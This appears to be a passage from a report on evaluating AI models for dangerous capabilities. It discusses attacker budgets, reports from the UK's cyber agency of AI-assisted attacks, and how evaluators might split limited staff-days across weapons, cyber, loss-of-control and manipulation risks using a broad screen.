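Historical evidence suggests that well-funded attackers are uncommon. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 money. But the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. An evaluator who planned only for the typical plot would have been unprepared for that group.

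Recent cyberattacks also mostly suggest attackers who spend less. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attackers used software designed for security testers, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had also described the danger as one of scale (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

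These attackers got much of their elicitation from other people's work, so an evaluator could match them fairly well by running the same public software, without building a specialist system. Capture-the-flag scores also don't measure what these attackers gain from AI. If a model makes a familiar attack ten times cheaper, attackers can hit many more organisations even though the model can't do anything a person couldn't. Evaluators would show this by reporting the cost of each success and how much human help the model needed.

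The NCSC's finding does not show that better-funded attackers are unimportant. Its evidence comes partly from organisations that reported incidents, and a state group that avoids detection would be missing from those reports. In December, the agency followed with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in leading models changes the risk for all organisations.

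An inability argument has to consider the strongest attacker it is meant to cover, because if that attacker fails, weaker ones should too. If the model is dangerous in that attacker's hands, the developer also needs to know how many weaker attackers could use it to cause harm. Evaluators can learn this by starting with a standard agent and a small budget, then gradually adding computing power, tools and expertise and recording the score at each stage.

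### Three ways to divide the effort

Suppose an evaluator has 100 staff-days for the Code's four risks. Dividing them equally gives each risk 25 days. The evaluator could instead give more days to the risks that seem most serious, or test all four briefly and spend the remaining days on any risk whose score comes near a threshold. The table gives the staff-days for each risk and, in brackets, how many points lower the score would be than if all 100 days had gone to that risk. It assumes that b is 10 points and that no work serves more than one risk.

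| Allocation | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 25 (6.0) | 25 (6.0) | 25 (6.0) | 25 (6.0) |
| Effort by risk, favouring weapons and cyber | 40 (4.0) | 40 (4.0) | 10 (10.0) | 10 (10.0) |
| Broad screen, then depth in cyber | 10 (10.0) | 70 (1.5) | 10 (10.0) | 10 (10.0) |

Giving every domain equal effort is simple and leaves none especially weak. But a domain where the model is far from dangerous then gets as much effort as one where a few points would change the decision.

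Allocating effort by risk makes sense if some harms would be much worse than others. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) applies the same idea within a domain and gives priority to capabilities that remove an attacker's main bottleneck, help with the hardest part of the work or allow attacks on a much larger scale. Testing whether the model can teach programming is of little use if the attackers are a company's own software developers. But evaluators have to judge the risks before they see the results, and they may neglect a domain for years because it seems less serious, as has happened with chemistry.

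Evaluators use the results of the broad screen to decide which domains to test further. In the example, each domain gets 10 days at first, so an attacker with 100 staff-days could score 10 points higher. If the danger threshold is 50 percent, evaluators can stop after the screen only in domains that score below 40. For the ten-person group with 650 staff-days, the cut-off falls to about 32. If all four domains score above the cut-off, each gets another 15 days, which is the same as dividing effort equally. The evaluators then need more staff, or the developer has to rely on safeguards.

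Microsoft already screens its models, mainly to decide which ones need closer testing. It runs general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, science and software engineering at several points in development and at least every six months. If a model shows leading capabilities, Microsoft then assesses it more deeply for specific dangers. Signatories of the EU Code must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life and extend them when the results warrant it.

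A screen with weak elicitation can underestimate what a model can do. One based on Meta's original buffer-overflow score for GPT-4 Turbo would have led evaluators to stop investigating far too early. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a competent agent from the start, reading some of the failed attempts and trying a second scaffold. They should also look more closely at any domain where scores are still rising quickly at the end of the screen, even if those scores are well below the cut-off.

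With those precautions, the broad screen is probably the best use of a limited budget in domains where tests are quick. A developer can also use it to decide where to bring in an outside specialist or offer an elicitation bounty. It works less well for biology, because a laboratory trial takes weeks, which leaves too little time to run one after the screen. A developer would have to start the trial earlier, on a previous version of the model, or keep strong safeguards in place until the trial is finished.
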